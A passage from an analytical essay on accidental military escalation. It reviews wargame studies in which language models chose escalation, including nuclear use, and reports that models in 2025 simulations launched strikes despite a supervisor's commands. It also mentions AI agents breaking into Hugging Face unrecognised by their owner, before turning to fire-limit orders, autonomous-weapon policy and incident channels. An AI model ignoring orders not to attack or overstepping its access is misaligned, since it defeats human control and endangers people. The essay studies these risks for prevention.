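Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side with the more aggressive move usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore normally lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that attacked there may simply have been following its instructions.

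In the 2024 test, the problem was instead that peaceful actions could offset a nuclear attack in the scoring. A de-escalating action could score as low as −2, while a nuclear attack scored 60, so a nation that took 30 actions worth −2 each and then launched one nuclear attack would have a total of zero. Because an average score can hide the act that matters most, it is useful to count nuclear attacks separately. Elbaum and Panter did so and found that the de-escalation prompt reduced the number to zero.

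*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which the models behaved more cautiously. Two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

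This suggests that goals matter, but the researchers ran each version only a few times. The game also let players describe their moves, while Payne's had them choose from a list. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. Two other researchers, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, suspect that the models' behavior comes from the texts they learn from, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation.

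Running the same game many times reduces the effect of chance but does not remove a model's bias. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the game. A model that has read many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis might repeat that history in a nuclear game.

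Newer models may also behave differently from the three Payne used. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, tests advanced models on escalation, nuclear proliferation and arms control.

### What these studies did not test

The table shows how close each study came to testing doubt about who started a clash, a rule that keeps the firing going, and the ability to stop firing.

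| Study | Doubt about who began | Rule to continue | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | not mentioned in the key findings | partly, through weapons set to act on their own | partly, because players struggled to manage the machines |
| Lin-Greenberg | no, every team knew Katunia had fired | no, each team wrote one plan | no, the game ended with the plan |
| Elbaum and Panter | no | no, new choices every day | only by choosing calmer actions |
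| Payne | no, but accidents hid whether a move was intended | no, a new choice every turn | only by choosing a calmer move |
| League and Dawson | none described | none described | only by choosing a way out |

None of these studies isolated the effect of any of the three. In the language-model games, no action continued without a new choice, so a nation that chose a peaceful action had stopped attacking, but at the Eastland and Westland posts, the firing continued unless someone intervened. Models in the 2025 simulations launched strikes despite a supervisor's commands, which suggests that a model may ignore an order not to attack. These strikes do not show whether a model would obey an order to stop firing once an exchange had begun.

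An experiment could test all three by starting each game with the Eastland private's stray round. Only some players would know who had fired it. In half the games, firing would continue unless a player used a turn to stop it. An order to stop would take effect immediately in some games and after a delay in others.

Combining these choices gives eight versions of the game. If researchers ran each version 20 times, they could compare 80 games with the other 80 for each of the three questions, and would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in escalation from 20 to 40 per cent of games.

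Language models could play all 160 games in hours, while Lin-Greenberg needed 28 people to play seven. But the results would mainly show how the models behave, so researchers would have to repeat some of the games with officers and officials to learn how people might respond.

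## How can a clash be stopped while its origin is still unknown?

Nobody has yet run a wargame that begins with the Eastland private's stray round, so the case for any remedy rests on reasoning and a few real incidents. Governments can change the orders that keep troops firing, how their armies communicate, how incidents are investigated, and how quickly they retaliate.

### Orders that run out

An order to fire until the enemy stops lets the enemy decide when the firing ends. An army can instead limit how many rounds a unit fires, how long it fires, or how far from the post it aims. A limit on distance would have kept the Eastland mortars from hitting a road behind the Westland post, but it would not have stopped the two posts from shooting at each other.

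An order to fire can also expire after a few minutes unless someone renews it. If the telephone line breaks, the firing stops when the order expires, much as American bombers under positive control would have turned back if their radios had failed.

The sergeant can order the post to open fire, but a battalion commander should decide whether to renew that order. The sergeant has only seconds to react and is under fire from then on. The commander, several kilometres away, can compare reports from other posts and telephone the other side.

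### A new order for the river posts

Suppose both armies issue the following order. A post that comes under fire may shoot back for two minutes at the place the shots came from. It must then take cover and stop firing for one minute. If it is still under fire, it may shoot for another two minutes, but it needs permission from battalion headquarters to shoot after that. These limits do not apply if enemy soldiers start to cross the river.

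| Time | Westland post | Eastland post |
|---|---|---|
| 02:15 | opens fire after the stray round | silent |
| 02:16 | firing | opens fire |
| 02:17 | pauses, hears Eastland firing | firing |
| 02:18 | fires again | pauses, hears Westland firing |
| 02:19 | firing | fires again |
| 02:20 | stops and calls battalion | firing |
| 02:21 | silent | stops and calls battalion |

The exchange ends after six minutes, although only the private knows about the jammed rifle. The reserve companies are still in their garrisons, so there is no column for the mortars to hit. Either battalion commander could still order more fire, but that would mean deliberately attacking an opponent who had just stopped firing.

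The new order gives the troops less protection if the attack is real. Suppose Eastland attacks for half an hour, and the Westland post loses one soldier every fifteen minutes while it shoots back and one every five minutes while it is silent. Under the old order, it loses two soldiers. Under the new one, it is silent for the one-minute pause and perhaps five more minutes while battalion decides, then fires for the other 24 minutes, so it loses 24/15 + 6/5, or 2.8. If a broken radio keeps it from getting permission, it can fire for only four minutes and loses about 5.5.

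Whether the new order is worthwhile depends on what share of clashes begin by accident. With a working radio, it leads to an average of 0.8 more soldiers' deaths in each real attack. If every accident under the old order killed six soldiers, as in the invented example, the new order would save lives once accidents caused more than about 12 per cent of clashes. If only one accident in ten ended that badly, the threshold would be 57 per cent. Neither threshold includes the risk of a wider war, which favours the new order, or any loss of deterrence, which counts against it.

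An army can make a pause in fire less dangerous by giving its units spare radios and thicker walls. American commanders probably could not order an unconditional pause, because their standing rules don't let a superior take away a unit's right to defend itself. They could require the pause only when the unit is safe under cover.

Limits may also invite probing. An opponent who learns of the four-minute limit can fire for five minutes, knowing the post will stop. Keeping the limit secret would help, but an opponent who doesn't know about the pause may think the gunners are reloading. A better answer is that the limit binds only the post. The government can still retaliate the next day if it decides the attack was deliberate. The objection is strongest where small attacks are common, because too few clashes may then be accidental to justify the loss of protection.

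### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main American policy on such limits for machines. It requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

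The directive does not set the number of minutes or kilometres. A gun that returns fire all night arguably complies if the commander wants it to. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot.

The automatic river guns, which set off their neighbours every five seconds, show why fire needs limits on both time and area. If each gun may fire for only 20 seconds unless an operator renews its authority, no more than about eight will be firing on a bank at once. But the firing will keep moving outwards along the river, because each new gun has its own 20 seconds. If alerts may also travel no further than five guns in either direction, the exchange stays within 11 guns on each bank and ends in less than a minute.

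The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. The exemption makes sense for shooting down missiles, but some of the weapons that leave the least time for human review in use also skip review by senior officials. A gun that shoots back at its attacker might not qualify, since the exemption covers weapons that intercept attacks. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons, so it would not cover a program like MonsterMind.

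The 2023 text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November.

The update could tighten or loosen the limits. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it also calls for the forces to adopt AI faster. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. In a letter about the update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to turn American allies against hosting US forces,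 and how the Pentagon would prevent manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. The letter is not evidence that anyone has tried this.

### The UN talks of November 2026

The directive binds only American forces. For more than ten years, governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

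Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single opponent can also block a protocol in 2028.

Even a binding protocol might do little about accidental escalation, because the talks focus mostly on protecting civilians and assigning responsibility. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would prevent some false detections, but two predictable guns that hit only military equipment could still keep each other firing. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law already applies to these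 weapons, but that law does not require either gun to stop first. A protocol could address this directly by requiring every autonomous weapon to stop firing after a set time unless a person renews its authorization.

### Talking before anyone admits fault

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to keep well clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. It did not limit the number of ships.

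These rules removed some of the acts that a nervous captain might take as signs of hostile intent. The two navies also met every year to review incidents and could complain through their naval attachés, so officers could compare accounts in private before politicians took public positions.

The evidence that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked is encouraging but weak. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a "quiet success" in a 1985 article, and American naval officials reported fewer serious incidents after 1972. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without firing at each other. But relations between the two countries had generally improved by 1972, which may explain some of the decline, and the navies that counted the incidents had reason to praise their own agreement. In February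 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to pass through those waters, and rules on safe manoeuvring could not settle that dispute.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. It would create a forum for governments to share information about military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing US–China talks about incidents at sea. A captain can see a gun turning towards the ship, but cannot see whether a drone's software is about to start an attack or whether anyone is controlling the drone. The parties might therefore need new signals, such as a radio message that a drone sends when it loses contact with its operator.

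The United States and China have found even general talks difficult. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

That November, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi reached an understanding that the newspaper describes as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The White House's account at the time was narrower, affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The narrower version would allow AI in the systems that warn of an attack, and those systems could mislead the person who decides. Since 2022, American policy has also required human involvement in actions critical to a president's decisions to end nuclear use, as well as to begin it.

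In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Nobody has publicly defined "major". A single gun returning fire probably would not qualify, although it could start a flash war.

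### The US–China incident channel

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that the United States and China would begin regular talks on AI and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise the channel but do not define "incident".

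The channel was apparently not yet operating by mid-November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) cited Bessent as saying that the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called it "proposed".

The technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo suggests a warning when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down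 a hospital. That higher threshold might have excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

A government also cannot warn of an attack that it does not know is its own, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents. A government should therefore be able to send a first message without admitting responsibility. It could report that something has happened, promise to hold fire until a stated time and ask the other side to do the same. The foreign ministers of Eastland and Westland could have exchanged such messages without settling who was to blame.

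Calls and messages between opposing militaries sometimes go unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. North Korea did not reply to South Korea's hotline message in 2020. A stop condition should therefore never depend on a reply. A one-way broadcast is still useful because the other side may hear it even if it refuses to talk. Armies should also expect lines to fail in a clash, or they may mistake a cut cable for a decision to attack.

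### A ceasefire before a verdict

In August 2008 Georgia and Russia went to war over the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and each blamed the other for starting it. They accepted a French-brokered ceasefire plan after five days. A European Union inquiry led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini reported in September 2009 that open fighting had begun with a Georgian attack on the town of Tskhinvali, and that there was not enough evidence for Georgia's claim of an earlier large-scale Russian invasion. It also described a long series of provocations and judged that much of Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence.

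If the two sides had waited for this verdict to stop fighting, they would have fought for another year. But a ceasefire that leaves troops where they are can reward whoever advanced first. Russia recognised South Ossetia as independent two weeks after the plan and kept forces there. An agreement can reduce this problem if it requires both armies to return to their earlier positions and states that neither side gives up its claims about who was responsible.

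A joint team from both armies can start investigating quickly because it is already on site, but its members may disagree on the important points. A neutral state or the United Nations is more credible, but it needs time to arrive and permission to enter. The UN Security Council can investigate a dispute under Article 34 of the Charter, though a permanent member may veto the investigation.

Observers with cameras and microphones on both banks could establish within an hour where the shots came from, but finding out who ordered them might take months of interviews and access to headquarters. Unlike the separate Thai and Cambodian observer teams, a single team that could cross the line would not depend on one government for everything it saw.

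A ceasefire should also oblige both sides to preserve evidence. If the Eastland armourer repairs and cleans the jammed rifle the next morning, he destroys the best evidence for the private's story. The obligation should also cover software logs, because a technician who resets a faulty drone may erase them.

### Two stray missiles

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan announced the crash the next day. On 11 March India admitted that it had launched the missile by accident and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not accept.

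In August India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures, so its first explanation had been at best incomplete. India still maintained that nobody had ordered an attack. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile in response but held back because something seemed wrong. If the report is right, a person stopped the retaliation before India had explained anything. Under an automatic rule to answer one missile with another, Pakistan would have had to fire.

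On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Associated Press, citing an American official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the report. Poland put some of its forces on higher alert and described the missile as Russian-made.

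That description could also fit a Ukrainian missile, because Ukraine used Soviet-designed missiles too. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders thought a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at first insisted the missile was not Ukrainian. NATO did not need to settle this disagreement before deciding not to retaliate against Russia. A reprisal on the first evening would probably have punished Russia for a missile Ukraine had fired.

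Like generous tit-for-tat, restraint in these two cases did not depend on finding out who had made the mistake. But restraint was easier for both governments because only one missile had landed in each case, waiting a day risked little, and nobody was still shooting at them. It would have been much harder for Pakistan if the missile had carried a warhead and hit a command centre.

### When an accident is a convenient story

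Suppose Westland fires one missile at Eastland and claims it was an accident. Westland could be lying and use Eastland's restraint to prepare the next strike. Eastland can agree to a pause without believing the claim, because it keeps the right to resume firing and to demand compensation later.

The pause should be too short for Westland to gain much from it. Trucks travelling at 30 kilometres an hour cover five kilometres in ten minutes. Eastland can watch the roads and end the pause if reinforcements approach. Both sides must know this condition in advance and suspend any standing plans to send reserves. Otherwise a routine column could look like treachery, as the Westland trucks did at 02:45.

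Repeated claims of accident deserve less trust. If a type of missile goes off by accident once in ten years on average, the chance of another accident within the next month is below 1 per cent, unless the same fault causes both. Eastland could therefore ask Westland to disconnect its remaining missiles of that type and let a neutral inspector confirm it. An honest Westland might still refuse if it feared an attack while the missiles were disconnected. Eastland could make the request easier to accept by limiting it to missiles within range of the river, or by disconnecting some of its own at the same time.
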